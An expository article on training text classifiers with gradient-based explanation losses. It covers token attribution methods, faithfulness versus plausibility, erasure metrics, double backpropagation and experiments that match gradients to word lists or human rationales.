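# Gradient-based explanation losses for text classifiers: faithfulness and accuracy

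## Text classifiers, token attributions and the meaning of faithfulness

A text classifier is a program that assigns a piece of text to one of a fixed set of categories, such as spam or not spam. Most modern classifiers are neural networks with millions of parameters, and nobody can tell why they made a prediction by inspecting those parameters. One common kind of explanation is an attribution, which scores each token of the input (a word or a piece of a word) by how much it mattered to the prediction.

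Researchers usually compute attributions after training a model, but a gradient-based explanation loss uses them during training. This loss is added to the ordinary classification objective and grows as the model's gradients (the slopes of its output with respect to its inputs) depart from a target, such as the words that a person marked as the reason for the label. The aim is a classifier that predicts well and whose gradients show which words its predictions depend on. Gradients that match the target may still misdescribe the model's computation, so assessing faithfulness requires defining what counts as a correct explanation and what it is an explanation of.

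Small classifiers remain in use alongside large language models, mainly because they are fast. Roitman (2026) writes in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* that a specialised model makes a decision in 10 to 70 milliseconds, while a language model that generates its answer takes half a second to five seconds. The guide lists uses including content moderation, fraud detection and clinical decision support.

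### From a review to a prediction

A classifier built on BERT, a transformer network from Google, might receive the film review "a gorgeous, witty, seductive movie", an example from *ICE* (Basu and Chakraborty, 2026). A tokenizer first cuts the review into tokens, which are pieces from a vocabulary of about 30,000, and puts a special classification token in front. BERT then represents each token as the sum of three embeddings, which are vectors of learned numbers: one for the token itself, one for its position and one for the text segment it belongs to (*Comparing BERT against traditional machine learning text classification*, 2020).

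The vectors pass through a stack of layers in which every token takes in information from the others. The operation that does this is attention:

$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V)=\text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V$$

Here the queries $Q$, keys $K$ and values $V$ are learned projections of the token vectors, and $d_k$ is the length of a key. Each row of the softmax matrix holds one token's attention weights, which sum to 1 and set how much that token draws from each of the others. After a few layers, the vector for "movie" also carries information about "gorgeous".

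The classifier makes its prediction from the last vector of the classification token, $h$. *Introduction to Neural Transfer Learning with Transformers for Social Science Text Analysis* (2021) gives the output layer as $\text{softmax}(\tanh(hW_1+b_1)W_2+b_2)$. The numbers that enter the softmax are the logits, one per class, and the softmax turns them into probabilities:

$$p_c=\frac{e^{z_c}}{\sum_k e^{z_k}}$$

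Suppose the logits for the review are 2.20 for "positive" and −0.74 for "negative". The probabilities are then 0.95 and 0.05.

During training, the cross-entropy loss $-\log p_y$ compares this output with the correct label $y$. The loss is 0.05 if the label is "positive" and 3.0 if it is "negative", and fine-tuning adjusts all of BERT's parameters to reduce it. One classifier may output 0.95 because of the word "gorgeous", while another may do so because of "movie", since the positive reviews in its training data happened to use "movie" and the negative ones "film". The second classifier would be using a shortcut, a cue that predicts the label in the training data without being a proper reason for it. Both classifiers have the same cross-entropy loss, because it depends only on the probability given to the correct label.

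### Scoring the tokens

Write $x_i$ for the embedding of token $i$ and $f_c(x)$ for the model's output for class $c$. Bastings and Filippova (2020), in *The elephant in the interpretability room*, set out how the main attribution methods apply to text. The simplest takes the length of the gradient at each token:

$$g_i=\left\lVert \nabla_{x_i} f_c(x)\right\rVert_2$$

A large gradient norm means that a small shift in the embedding would change the output a lot. The norm is never negative, so it does not show whether a word counts for or against the class.

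Input times gradient is the dot product of the gradient with the embedding itself:

$$s_i=\nabla_{x_i} f_c(x)\cdot x_i$$

Gradient-times-input is a linear estimate of how much the output would fall if a word's embedding were reduced to zero, and it can be positive or negative. Bastings and Filippova distinguish sensitivity (how much a change at a position would matter) from saliency (how much the word at that position contributed).

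Integrated gradients, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) introduced in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, replaces the single slope with an average of slopes. The method needs a baseline $b$, an input that stands for the absence of information. It then follows the straight line from the baseline to the real input:

$$IG_i=(x_i-b_i)\cdot\int_0^1 \nabla_{x_i} f_c\big(b+\alpha(x-b)\big)\,d\alpha$$

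For text, Sundararajan and colleagues recommend the all-zero embedding as the baseline. It corresponds to no real word, but they argue that training tends to give unimportant words short vectors, which makes zero a natural way to represent a word with no importance. In practice a program approximates the integral with a sum, and they found that 20 to 300 steps were enough to come within 5 per cent of its value.

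Integrated gradients is attractive because it satisfies completeness, meaning that the scores add up exactly to $f_c(x)-f_c(b)$. By the chain rule, the rate at which the output changes along the line from $b$ to $x$ is the sum over tokens of $\nabla_{x_i}f_c\cdot(x_i-b_i)$. Integrating this rate gives the total change in output, and integrating each token's term gives its attribution, so the attributions sum to the total change.

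A toy model with two tokens and one-dimensional embeddings shows how much the methods can differ. Let $f=x_1x_2$, with $x_1=2$ and $x_2=3$, so the output is 6, and let the baseline be zero.

| Method | Token 1 | Token 2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient norm | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| Input times gradient | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| Integrated gradients | 3 | 3 | 6 |

Only integrated gradients accounts for the output of 6. The gradient norm ranks one token above the other, while the remaining methods rank them equal.

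Gradients also depend on the choice of output. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) takes $f_c$ to be the logit, but one can also differentiate the probability. With two classes, the gradient of the probability is $p(1-p)$ times the gradient of the difference between the logits. This factor shrinks as the classifier grows confident, to 0.0475 at $p=0.95$, so the gradient of the probability shrinks even where the gradients of the logits stay the same.

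Attention weights are a different kind of score because computing them requires no differentiation. In *Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction*, Jain, Pinter and colleagues (2020) used the attention weights from the classification token to every other token in BERT's second-to-last layer. They averaged these weights over the layer's heads, which are its separate sets of attention weights, and summed them over the pieces of each word. By this layer, however, the vector at "movie" blends information from the whole sentence, so a high weight on it need not mean that the word "movie" mattered. Bastings and Filippova add that attention reflects one point in the computation, whereas gradient methods follow the whole path from embedding to output.

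Sarpong and Commey conclude that every attribution method defines importance through a choice of baseline, path or other reference. They cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. Anyone designing an explanation loss has to choose one method, and the loss then builds that method's assumptions into training.

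### Faithfulness and plausibility

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argue that an explanation's plausibility should not be confused with its faithfulness. Plausibility is how convincing the explanation is to people. Where people have marked the words that justify a label (a human rationale), one can measure plausibility as agreement with those marks. Faithfulness is how accurately the explanation reflects the process that produced the prediction. If two attributions disagree, the one that looks more sensible is therefore not necessarily the more faithful.

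The classifier that learned the "movie" shortcut shows the difference between faithfulness and plausibility. An attribution that puts all the weight on "movie" looks like a malfunction, but it correctly shows a fault in the classifier, so it is faithful and implausible. Putting the weight on "gorgeous" instead would be plausible but unfaithful, which is more dangerous because it hides the fault. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and takes the accompanying explanation for the model's real reasoning. They write that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst outcome in that case.

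Explanations that look strange to people are not necessarily faithful. Basu and Chakraborty examined cases in which a gradient attribution picked out "a" rather than adjectives such as "gorgeous". Under both of their ways of removing words, the chosen tokens did worse than every random set of the same size, so these explanations were wrong as well as implausible. In a larger comparison, on a dataset of sentence pairs with human rationales, they found no detectable correlation between an explanation's agreement with people and its faithfulness in any of three language models ($|r|<0.04$). With about 400 examples per model, they could have missed a correlation weaker than about 0.14, so the result rules out a strong link but not a weak one.

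For this reason Jacovi and Goldberg exclude human judgement from tests of faithfulness. People who could tell whether an explanation matched the model's computation would not need the explanation. Jacovi and Goldberg also exclude correct labels, because wrong predictions need faithful explanations as much as right ones do. So if an explanation loss trains attributions to match human rationales, better agreement with people shows that the training met its target, but not whether the attributions are faithful.

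A test of faithfulness needs to measure reliance, which is the effect a token actually has on the output, regardless of its attribution score. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) turn this into two conditions in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*. The scores must predict, within a stated tolerance, how the output changes when someone intervenes on the input, for instance by removing a word. The model's training must also have covered inputs altered in that way, because otherwise the output may change only because the input is unlike the training data.

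Even a good attribution meets such conditions only in part. Giving each token one score suits a model in which words contribute independently, but the words in "not bad" don't contribute independently. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore regard strict faithfulness as unattainable and propose judging it by degree. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, likewise treats explanations as simplified approximations of a model's inner workings.

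### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

The most widely used measures of faithfulness for text come from DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), whose benchmark *ERASER* collected seven datasets with human rationales. Both are erasure tests, which delete tokens and record how the prediction changes. Let $p(x)$ be the probability of the class that the model predicts for the full text, and let $r$ be the highlighted tokens. Then

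$$\text{comprehensiveness}=p(x)-p(x\setminus r)$$

$$\text{sufficiency}=p(x)-p(r)$$

where $x\setminus r$ is the text without the highlighted tokens and $p(r)$ is the probability for those tokens alone.

Suppose an attribution highlights "gorgeous", "witty" and "seductive" in a movie review. Given the full review, the classifier assigns its predicted class a probability of 0.95. Removing the three words leaves "a movie" and lowers the probability to 0.40, so comprehensiveness is 0.95 − 0.40 = 0.55. The three words alone get 0.90, so sufficiency is 0.95 − 0.90 = 0.05. The attribution does well on both measures, since higher comprehensiveness and lower sufficiency are better.

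An explanation can score well on sufficiency but poorly on comprehensiveness when a text contains more than one good cue. If the explanation highlights only "gorgeous", that word alone may keep the probability at 0.88, a sufficiency of 0.07. If that word is deleted, "witty" and "seductive" may still hold the probability at 0.93, a comprehensiveness of only 0.02. The highlighted word was enough for the prediction, but the explanation left out most of what supported it.

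Attributions are graded scores, so evaluators must decide how many tokens count as highlighted. DeYoung and colleagues either use the average number that human annotators mark in that dataset, or average the results over cut-offs at the top 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50 per cent of tokens. They also report results for random scores. This comparison is necessary because deleting almost any tokens can lower the predicted probability, in part because the remaining text is unlike the model's training data.

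Plausibility and faithfulness can coincide, but neither is evidence for the other. In the benchmark's film-review results from 2019, attention agreed best with the human rationales, scoring 0.417 on a measure of ranking quality, ahead of the gradient at 0.385 and LIME at 0.280. (LIME fits a simple model to the classifier's outputs on altered copies of the text.) The order was reversed on comprehensiveness, with LIME at 0.187, the gradient at 0.142 and attention at 0.129, compared with 0.058 for random scores. On the benchmark's sentence-pair data, however, LIME scored highest on both measures.

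Some papers reverse and normalise the sufficiency scale, so that higher is better. Basu and Chakraborty divide $p(r)-p(\emptyset)$ by $p(x)-p(\emptyset)$, where $p(\emptyset)$ is the probability for an empty input. A score of 1 means the highlighted words alone give the same probability as the full input. If an empty input gets 0.50, the review's sufficiency of 0.05 becomes 0.40/0.45, or 0.89.

### Describing the computation or changing it

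Training with an explanation loss changes the model's parameters, which determine both its predictions and its gradients. It can therefore make a token's attribution match the model's reliance on that token by changing either one.

Training with an explanation loss may make the gradients describe what the classifier relies on without changing that reliance. Sundararajan and colleagues point out that two networks with equal outputs on all inputs have equal gradients, but those inputs include every point in the continuous embedding space, and real texts occupy only scattered points in it. No sentence contains a word halfway between "gorgeous" and "dull", for example. Training can therefore change the function between these points, including its slopes, while barely changing the predictions for actual texts.

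Changing a classifier can also make its computation easier to describe. Chrysostomou and Aletras (2021) tried this for attention in *Improving the Faithfulness of Attention-based Explanations with Task-specific Information for Text Classification*. Their classifiers multiply each token's contribution by an extra learned score that depends on the word but not its context, so the prediction depends less on vectors that mix information from different tokens. Accuracy stayed about level in most settings, although one variant fell from 0.91 to 0.85 in F1 (a score that combines precision and recall) with BERT on short film reviews. Whether the new computation was easier to describe depended on the attribution method. For one type of attention, when they ranked tokens by attention weight times its gradient, deleting the top-ranked token reversed 11.8 per cent of predictions, up from 8.2. When they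 ranked tokens by attention weight alone, the figure fell from 5.4 to 4.3 per cent.

In both cases, the explanation has to fit the trained model. For example, Jain and colleagues use one classifier to choose a snippet of the text and train a second to predict from that snippet alone. The snippet is a faithful explanation of the second classifier but may be a poor explanation of the first.

Some invented figures for the film review show what can happen when the target of the explanation loss is "gorgeous" alone.

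| Classifier | Fall in probability without "gorgeous" | Fall without "movie" | Marked by the gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training with the loss | 0.30 | 0.25 | "a" |
| After: better description | 0.30 | 0.25 | "gorgeous", "movie" |
| After: changed computation | 0.45 | 0.02 | "gorgeous" |
| After: changed appearance | 0.30 | 0.25 | "gorgeous" |

The better description is faithful but doesn't match the target, because the target leaves out "movie", a word the classifier still relies on. The changed computation matches the target and is faithful to the new classifier, although the same explanation would have been unfaithful to the old one. The changed appearance also matches the target, but it is unfaithful because the prediction still depends on "movie". The explanation loss is equally low in the last two cases, so telling them apart requires measuring how much the classifier relies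 on that word.

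## How a gradient-based explanation loss is computed and trained

An explanation loss changes a classifier in the same way as the classification loss does. The training program works out how the loss would respond to a small change in each weight, then moves every weight in the direction that lowers it. In joint training the program minimises the sum of the two losses:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=\mathcal{L}_{\text{cls}}(\theta)+\lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{expl}}(\theta),\qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{expl}}=D(s,t)$$

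Here $\theta$ is all the weights, $s$ is the attribution scores of the tokens, $t$ is the target scores, and $D$ measures the distance between $s$ and $t$. $\lambda$ sets how much the explanation loss counts. Ferreira, Titov and Aziz (2024), in *Explanation Regularisation through the Lens of Attributions*, use this form for text classifiers and also test constrained training, which holds the explanation loss below a fixed bound. *Hybrid Attribution Priors for Explainable and Robust Model Training* (2025) applies an explanation loss to small classifiers such as BERT and RoBERTa.

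### One training step

A training step begins with an ordinary forward pass. The program looks up the token embeddings $x_1,\dots,x_n$, runs them through the layers to get the logits, and computes the cross-entropy loss.

The program then takes one number from the output, for example the logit $f_c$ of the correct class, and differentiates it with respect to the embeddings. This first backward pass gives each token a gradient vector as long as its embedding (768 numbers in the standard BERT). The program reduces each vector to one score, for example with the gradient norm or input times gradient. The explanation loss is the distance $D$ between these scores and the target.

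So far no weight has changed. To find out how the weights should change, the program differentiates again, this time with respect to $\theta$:

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{expl}}=\sum_i \frac{\partial D}{\partial s_i}\,\nabla_\theta s_i$$

The scores $s_i$ are computed from derivatives, so $\nabla_\theta s_i$ contains second derivatives $\partial^2 f_c/\partial\theta\,\partial x_i$, which measure how much the slope at token $i$ changes when a weight changes. The program adds $\lambda$ times the gradient of the explanation loss to the gradient of the classification loss and updates the weights with the sum. After training, the classifier makes predictions in the usual way, without explanation targets or extra computation.

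Differentiating twice in this way is called double backpropagation, and it is much older than the idea of training explanations. According to *Gradient Regularization Improves Accuracy of Discriminative Models* (2017), Drucker and LeCun introduced it in 1991 and had to derive the gradients by hand, whereas modern software needs only a few lines of code. *A Closer Look at Double Backpropagation* (Etmann, 2019) describes it as ordinary backpropagation through a network of twice the depth, whose first half is the forward pass and whose second half is the backward pass.

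The method can work in networks built from ReLUs, units that output zero for negative inputs and pass positive inputs through unchanged. The logits of such a network are piecewise linear in the input, so their slope is constant within each piece. But the slope depends on the weights, as Etmann points out, so training can change it. The slope can also jump when a weight update moves an input from one piece to another, though averaging over a batch of examples smooths out most of these jumps.

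### The original penalty

Drucker and LeCun penalised the gradient at every input, to make the network less sensitive in general. Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, penalised it only where someone had marked the input as irrelevant. Earlier researchers had used human rationales to train other kinds of classifier, but this was the first use of input gradients for the purpose that Ross and colleagues knew of. Their loss is

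$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{cls}}+\lambda_1\sum_{n,d}\left(A_{nd}\,\frac{\partial S_n}{\partial x_{nd}}\right)^2+\lambda_2\lVert\theta\rVert_2^2,\qquad S_n=\sum_k\log\hat y_{nk}$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{\text{cls}}$ is the total cross-entropy, $n$ runs over examples, $d$ over input features and $k$ over classes, and $\hat y$ is the predicted probability. The mask $A_{nd}$ is 1 if feature $d$ is irrelevant in example $n$ and 0 otherwise. The last term is a standard penalty on large weights. If the mask is 0 everywhere, ordinary training remains.

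The loss sets a target gradient of zero for marked features and no target for unmarked ones. Ross and colleagues considered making gradients large on relevant features instead, but rejected this because nobody knows in advance how large they should be. A confident classifier may legitimately have small gradients even on the features it depends on.

Their text experiment used posts from two internet discussion groups, one on atheism and one on Christianity. They represented each post by 5,000 numbers, one per vocabulary term, based on how often the term occurs in the post and how rare it is elsewhere. Each term has a single gradient, so the gradients need no aggregation. A small network with two hidden layers reached 94 per cent accuracy without any penalty. Its gradients linked "church", "service" and "13" to Christianity and "edu" to atheism, though "13" and "edu" look like shortcuts.

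The founding paper took its masks for text from the network itself rather than marking "13" and "edu" as irrelevant, so it contains no test of human-marked words on text. They trained a network, masked every feature whose gradient was at least 0.67 times the largest, trained a new network with the gradient penalty on those features, and repeated the process. The most important words changed from round to round and stayed mostly sensible. Training accuracy mostly stayed high, but test accuracy was unstable.

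The evidence for human-specified masks comes from images and tables, where Ross and colleagues had planted the shortcuts themselves:

- **Handwritten digits (images).** They added a grey patch whose shade gave away the digit in training but was random in the test. Test accuracy fell to 55 per cent, against 96 per cent on normal digits. Penalising the gradients on the patch restored the normal level.
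- **Tumour data (a table).** They joined four measurements of iris flowers to medical records so that the flowers also predicted the label. Removing the flower columns at test time cut accuracy from 92 to 81 per cent. After training with the penalty, accuracy was almost the same with and without them.

Both tests change the input and record how the predictions change, so they measure what the model relies on, not just its gradient. They support the claim in *Training Machine Learning Models by Regularizing their Explanations* (Ross, 2018) that the penalty "actually changes why our model makes predictions", at least for small networks and planted shortcuts. For text, the evidence for faithfulness is that the gradients agree with LIME. Quintin, who reviewed the paper on the Alignment Forum, found this disappointing and would have preferred a test that deletes parts of the input.

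### A linear example

A small example shows how the penalty can change which words a classifier relies on. Suppose a classifier recognises only two words, "terrible" with weight 2.0 and "Tuesday" with weight 1.0, and adds the weights of the words present to get the logit for "negative review". "Tuesday" is a shortcut that the classifier learned because many of the bad reviews in its training data mention that day. For a negative review containing both words, each input is 1, the logit is 3 and the probability of "negative" is 0.953.

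The gradient of the logit with respect to the "Tuesday" input is simply its weight, $w_2$. The explanation loss is the square of that gradient, $w_2^2$, with $\lambda=1$ and a learning rate of 0.1. The cross-entropy has a gradient of $-(1-0.953)=-0.047$ for each weight, so on its own it would increase both slightly. The penalty adds $2w_2=2$ for the second weight only:

$$w_1 \leftarrow 2.0-0.1\times(-0.047)\approx 2.005$$

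$$w_2 \leftarrow 1.0-0.1\times(-0.047+2)\approx 0.805$$

Repeating the step continues the trend:

| | Weight of "terrible" | Weight of "Tuesday" | Probability of "negative" | Probability without "Tuesday" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 2.000 | 1.000 | 0.953 | 0.881 |
| After 1 step | 2.005 | 0.805 | 0.943 | 0.881 |
| After 10 steps | 2.078 | 0.146 | 0.902 | 0.889 |

Deleting "Tuesday" lowers the probability by 0.072 at first, but by only 0.014 after ten training steps, so the model now relies less on the word. This happens because, in a linear model, $w_2$ is both the slope of the logit at "Tuesday" and the amount the logit drops when the word is deleted, so training that reduces one also reduces the other. In a network with several layers, the slope and the drop are different quantities, so a small slope doesn't guarantee a small drop.

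Even in the linear case, the penalty has two drawbacks. It lowers the classifier's confidence in a correct answer, raising the cross-entropy on this review from 0.05 to 0.10. It also covers only the marked word, so if "Tuesday" always appeared with "yesterday", the classifier could rely on "yesterday" instead and make the same predictions.

### Which output to differentiate

The gradient of the logit is only one option. With two classes, every common choice gives the gradient of the difference between the logits, multiplied by a factor that depends on how confident the classifier is. Writing $p$ for the probability of the correct class, the sizes of these factors are:

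| Quantity differentiated | Factor | At $p=0.5$ | At $p=0.95$ | At $p=0.99$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of logits | $1$ | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Probability | $p(1-p)$ | 0.25 | 0.048 | 0.010 |
| Cross-entropy loss | $1-p$ | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| Sum of log-probabilities | $2p-1$ | 0 | 0.90 | 0.98 |

When the explanation loss penalizes gradients of the probability or the cross-entropy, the penalty is close to zero on examples that the classifier already gets right with confidence. Training can then lower the explanation loss just by making the classifier more confident. If both weights in the linear example double, the gradient of the probability at "Tuesday" falls from 0.045 to 0.005, even though the word now adds twice as much to the logit.

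Ross and colleagues chose the sum of log-probabilities because it worked best in practice. Its gradient stays large for confident predictions, but with two classes it vanishes at the decision boundary, where the classifier is undecided. Joshi, Chan and colleagues (2022) differentiate logits in *ER-Test*. During training, they can compute the scores for the correct class even when the classifier predicts another, which makes sense if the target is a human rationale for the correct label.

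The most direct comparison of these options uses images, not text. Faruqui and Dubey (2026), in *Explanation-Aware Learning for Enhanced Interpretability in Biomedical Imaging*, trained 224 classifiers on chest X-rays, covering seven diseases, eight losses and four values of $\lambda$. Their explanation loss penalised heat maps that fell outside boxes drawn by radiologists. They computed the maps with Grad-CAM, which uses gradients at the last convolutional layer instead of at the input. Losses based on the difference between the two logits placed more of the heat map inside the boxes than losses based on probabilities, and the squared difference gave the most consistent results. Losses based on the disease class's logit alone did poorly on every measure of the maps. Most of the losses gave about the same accuracy.

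Faruqui and Dubey suggest that probabilities did worse because they saturate near 0 and 1, leaving little gradient to learn from. That doesn't fit their method well, because they rescale every heat map to run from 0 to 1 before computing the loss. The gradients of the plain logit difference and the plain probability difference differ only by a positive factor, which rescaling cancels, so in exact arithmetic both give the same map and loss. The advantage they measured may come from rounding of very small gradients or from variation between training runs. Their loss also counts pixels above a threshold, a step function whose derivative is zero almost everywhere, and they don't explain how they differentiated it. They measured agreement with the radiologists' boxes, so their results concern plausibility.

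### Comparing the scores with a target

Suppose the tokens "a", "gorgeous" and "movie" have scores of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.4, and the target is 1 for "gorgeous" and 0 for the others. Four of the distances that Joshi and colleagues compared give quite different losses:

| Distance | Formula | Loss here |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute error | $\frac1n\sum_i \lvert s_i-t_i\rvert$ | 0.333 |
| Squared error | $\frac1n\sum_i (s_i-t_i)^2$ | 0.140 |
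| KL divergence | $\frac1n\sum_i t_i\log(t_i/s_i)$ | 0.231 |
| Order loss | $\sum_{i:\,t_i=1}\min\!\big(\frac{s_i}{\max_{j:\,t_j=0}s_j}-1,\,0\big)^2$ | 0 |

Squared error mainly corrects the largest discrepancies and hardly affects scores that are nearly right. Absolute error has a gradient of the same size at any distance from the target, so it can drive a small unwanted score to zero. In the KL divergence, terms with a target of 0 drop out, so it limits the score of "movie" only if the scores must add up to a fixed total, so that raising "gorgeous" lowers the rest. The order loss is already zero here because "gorgeous" outranks the other two tokens. Because it requires only this ranking, it tolerates imperfect human marks better.

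Joshi and colleagues trained classifiers on short film reviews and tested them on other kinds of review. With input times gradient, absolute error gave the best out-of-domain accuracy, reaching 94.6 per cent on Yelp reviews, compared with 92.2 for squared error and 92.1 without an explanation loss. In-domain accuracy was about 94 per cent for every distance measure. On a second task, judging whether one sentence follows from another, no distance measure was consistently best.

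Each average covers only three training runs, so some of the gaps are probably noise. Huber loss, another distance they tried, equals half the squared error under their settings, yet it scored 1.8 points higher than squared error on long film reviews. Ferreira and colleagues later used absolute error with input times gradient on the same training data, with 15 runs per setting. Joint training raised the F1 score on Yelp only from 94.4 to 94.7. The 2022 results are therefore weak evidence for preferring one distance over another.

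The scale of the scores matters as well. Input times gradient can be negative or greater than 1, whereas attention weights are positive and sum to 1. Ferreira and colleagues therefore adjust the target to the type of score. If an annotator marked five words, each has a target of 0.2 for attention but 1 for input times gradient. A fixed target of 1 specifies how much each word should contribute, which the annotator never did. Dividing the scores by their total avoids this by training only each word's share, but then the loss is the same whether the classifier depends on the words strongly or hardly at all.

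Without normalisation, a penalty can also work by shrinking all the gradients together. Quintin suggests this is why training with random cues helped about as much as training with human cues in work on visual question answering.

### Setting λ

Ross and colleagues recommend raising $\lambda$ until the two losses are about equal in size, which in most of their experiments meant setting it to 1,000. A value ten times too large or too small made little difference, but far larger values overwhelmed the classification loss, and the classifier guessed at random. They warn against the usual method of picking the value with the best accuracy on held-out data, because held-out data from the same source contain the same shortcuts, so a classifier that uses them scores higher.

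A value of $\lambda$ from one paper is of little use in another, because its effect depends on the scale of the scores and on whether the loss sums or averages them. In the linear example, the cross-entropy starts at 0.05 and the penalty at 1, so by the rule of equal sizes $\lambda$ should be about 0.05. The first step would then lower the weight of "Tuesday" only from 1 to 0.995, and removing the shortcut would take many more steps.

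When $\lambda$ is too large, the network can also shrink its gradients without learning a better decision boundary. On a toy problem with two input features, Ross found that a dominant penalty led the network to flatten its output in odd regions instead, usually near the edge of the training data. In the X-ray study, raising $\lambda$ from 0.25 to 1 left median accuracy about the same but lowered the mean slightly and widened the spread, so most of the drop came from a few classifiers. At the higher value, a larger share of the total heat lay inside the radiologists' boxes, but the maps overlapped fewer of the boxes.

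### Time and memory

Etmann counts the large matrix operations in a plain network of $L$ layers. An ordinary training step needs $2L-1$ of them. Penalising a gradient generally raises this to $5L-2$, but only to $4L-1$ if it is the gradient of the classification loss, because the program can then reuse part of the work. With 12 layers the counts are 23, 58 and 47, so a step with the penalty needs about two to two and a half times as many operations as an ordinary one. These ratios are only a guide for BERT, because a transformer layer contains several such operations and its attention multiplies activations by each other.

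Penalising the gradient of every class separately takes far more computation. With $L$ layers and $C$ classes, it requires $2L-1+C(3L-1)$ operations, or 723 for 12 layers and 20 classes. Ross and colleagues avoid this by summing the log-probabilities before differentiating, so they compute only one gradient.

Measured times for image classifiers are in the same range. Finlay and Oberman (2019), in *Scaleable input gradient regularization for adversarial robustness*, penalised the size of the whole gradient $g=\nabla_x\ell$ of the loss $\ell$, and found double backpropagation too slow for large networks. They replaced the second differentiation with a finite difference:

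$$\lVert g\rVert_2^2\approx\left(\frac{\ell(x+hd)-\ell(x)}{h}\right)^2,\qquad d=\frac{g}{\lVert g\rVert_2}$$

The program computes the direction $d$ once, treats it as fixed, takes a small step $h$ along it and measures how much the loss changes. This takes only two ordinary backward passes. Even with this shortcut, training took 5.2 hours instead of 2.1 on CIFAR-10, a set of small images, and about 33 hours instead of 20 on the much larger ImageNet.

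Memory is often the tighter limit. An ordinary backward pass can discard its intermediate results as it goes, but double backpropagation has to keep them for the second differentiation. Faruqui and Dubey trained on only 12 images at a time, partly for this reason.

This extra computation limits which attribution methods can be used in an explanation loss. Input times gradient needs one extra backward pass per text, while integrated gradients needs one for every point on its path. Even the minimum of 20 steps given by Sundararajan and colleagues would require 20 gradients per text at every update. Ferreira and colleagues trained with input times gradient and two attention-based methods, and used the methods that need more computation only to analyse the finished classifiers. Most explanation losses therefore train an attribution that is faster to compute, even where a slower one describes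 the classifier better.

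## Training gradients to match human rationales

An explanation loss can teach a classifier something beyond its training labels only if the target comes from outside the classifier. Researchers have used fixed lists of words, words that people marked in each text, and scores computed with a larger language model as targets. All three have raised accuracy in some experiments, but it is often unclear whether the classifier improved because it learned better reasons.

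### Word lists

A word list is the target that takes the least work to create, because one list serves every text. Liu and Avci (2019), in *Incorporating Priors with Feature Attribution on Text Classification*, used one to repair a toxicity classifier. They trained a small convolutional network on about 96,000 comments from Wikipedia discussion pages. After ordinary training, the network gave "I am gay" a 0.915 probability of being toxic and "I am straight" only 0.085. It had learned to treat identity terms as signs of toxicity because some of them correlated with toxicity in the training comments.

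Their loss trains integrated gradients towards a fixed value $k$ for the listed words only:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{cls}}+\lambda\sum_{i\in I}(a_i-k)^2$$

Here $a_i$ is the attribution of token $i$ for the toxic class, and $I$ contains the positions of listed words. For identity terms, $k=0$ and $\lambda=10^6$. With 50 steps along the path, training took 30 minutes instead of one, and using 10 steps cut this to six minutes. Integrated gradients are therefore practical as a training target for a small network.

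After this training, "I am gay" scored 0.141 and "I am straight" 0.144. Liu and Avci also filled templates such as "Being ___ is wonderful" and "I hate ___" with different identity terms. They added up how far each term's false positive rate was from the overall rate. This total fell from 2.77 to 0.01, and the same total for false negatives fell from 3.51 to 0.11. Accuracy on ordinary comments rose from 95.5 to 95.8 per cent. Replacing every identity term with one placeholder also removed the differences between terms, but it lowered accuracy to 93.9 per cent and F1 from 0.728 to 0.607.

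The templates test the classifier's predictions, not its attributions. They show that it came to treat identity terms alike, but not that it ignores them, since a classifier that relied equally on every term would also pass. Liu and Avci acknowledge that ignoring identity terms also has a drawback, because the classifier then ignores them even when someone uses one as an insult.

In a second experiment they listed toxic words and set $k=1$, to help a classifier with little training data. Accuracy rose a lot when they used 1 or 5 per cent of the data, and the benefit shrank as they added more. But with so little data, a rule that flagged any comment containing a listed word did better than both the ordinary classifier and the one trained with the list. The gain probably came from the information in the list, which the ordinary classifier never received.

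A target of 1 is also hard to satisfy. Because of completeness, the scores in a comment can't add up to more than 1, so two listed words can both reach the target only if the other words' scores add up to −1 or less.

### Marked words and unfamiliar texts

Marking the words in each text takes more work, but the marks can reflect context. In 2022 Joshi and colleagues tested whether such marks help classifiers on texts unlike their training data. They used three kinds of test:

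- **Unseen datasets** contain the same task from another source, such as product reviews for a classifier trained on short film reviews.
- **Contrast sets** contain real texts that people edited slightly so that the right label changes. A classifier gets credit only if it labels the original and all its edited versions correctly.
- **Functional tests** contain sentences written from templates to check one ability, such as handling negation or typing errors.

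The table gives their results for sentiment classifiers trained with input times gradient and absolute error. The word lists were general sentiment dictionaries.

| Test (per cent correct) | No explanation loss | Marked words | Word lists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short film reviews (in-domain) | 94.2 | 94.1 | 94.5 |
| Amazon product reviews | 90.7 | 92.0 | 92.0 |
| Long film reviews | 89.8 | 95.5 | 95.8 |
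| Contrast sets | 73.9 | 81.5 | 83.5 |

Word lists did as well as marked words on these tests, even though a list doesn't reflect why a particular review is positive. The benefit may therefore come from a general hint that sentiment words matter. On the functional tests, however, marked words lowered the average failure rate of these classifiers, but word lists didn't.

On the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, most of the distances raised the F1 score on an unseen dataset from 46.2 to between 52 and 55. The baseline was weak, since guessing among the three classes would score about 33. On that task's contrast sets, the share of fully correct groups stayed near 17 per cent.

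The three runs behind each average varied a lot, with a standard deviation of 6.8 points for the ordinary classifier on long film reviews. When Joshi and colleagues marked a random 5 per cent of the training texts, accuracy on Yelp was 93.4 per cent, but when they marked half the texts it was 91.9 per cent, slightly below ordinary training. It is hard to see why marking ten times as many texts would lower accuracy.

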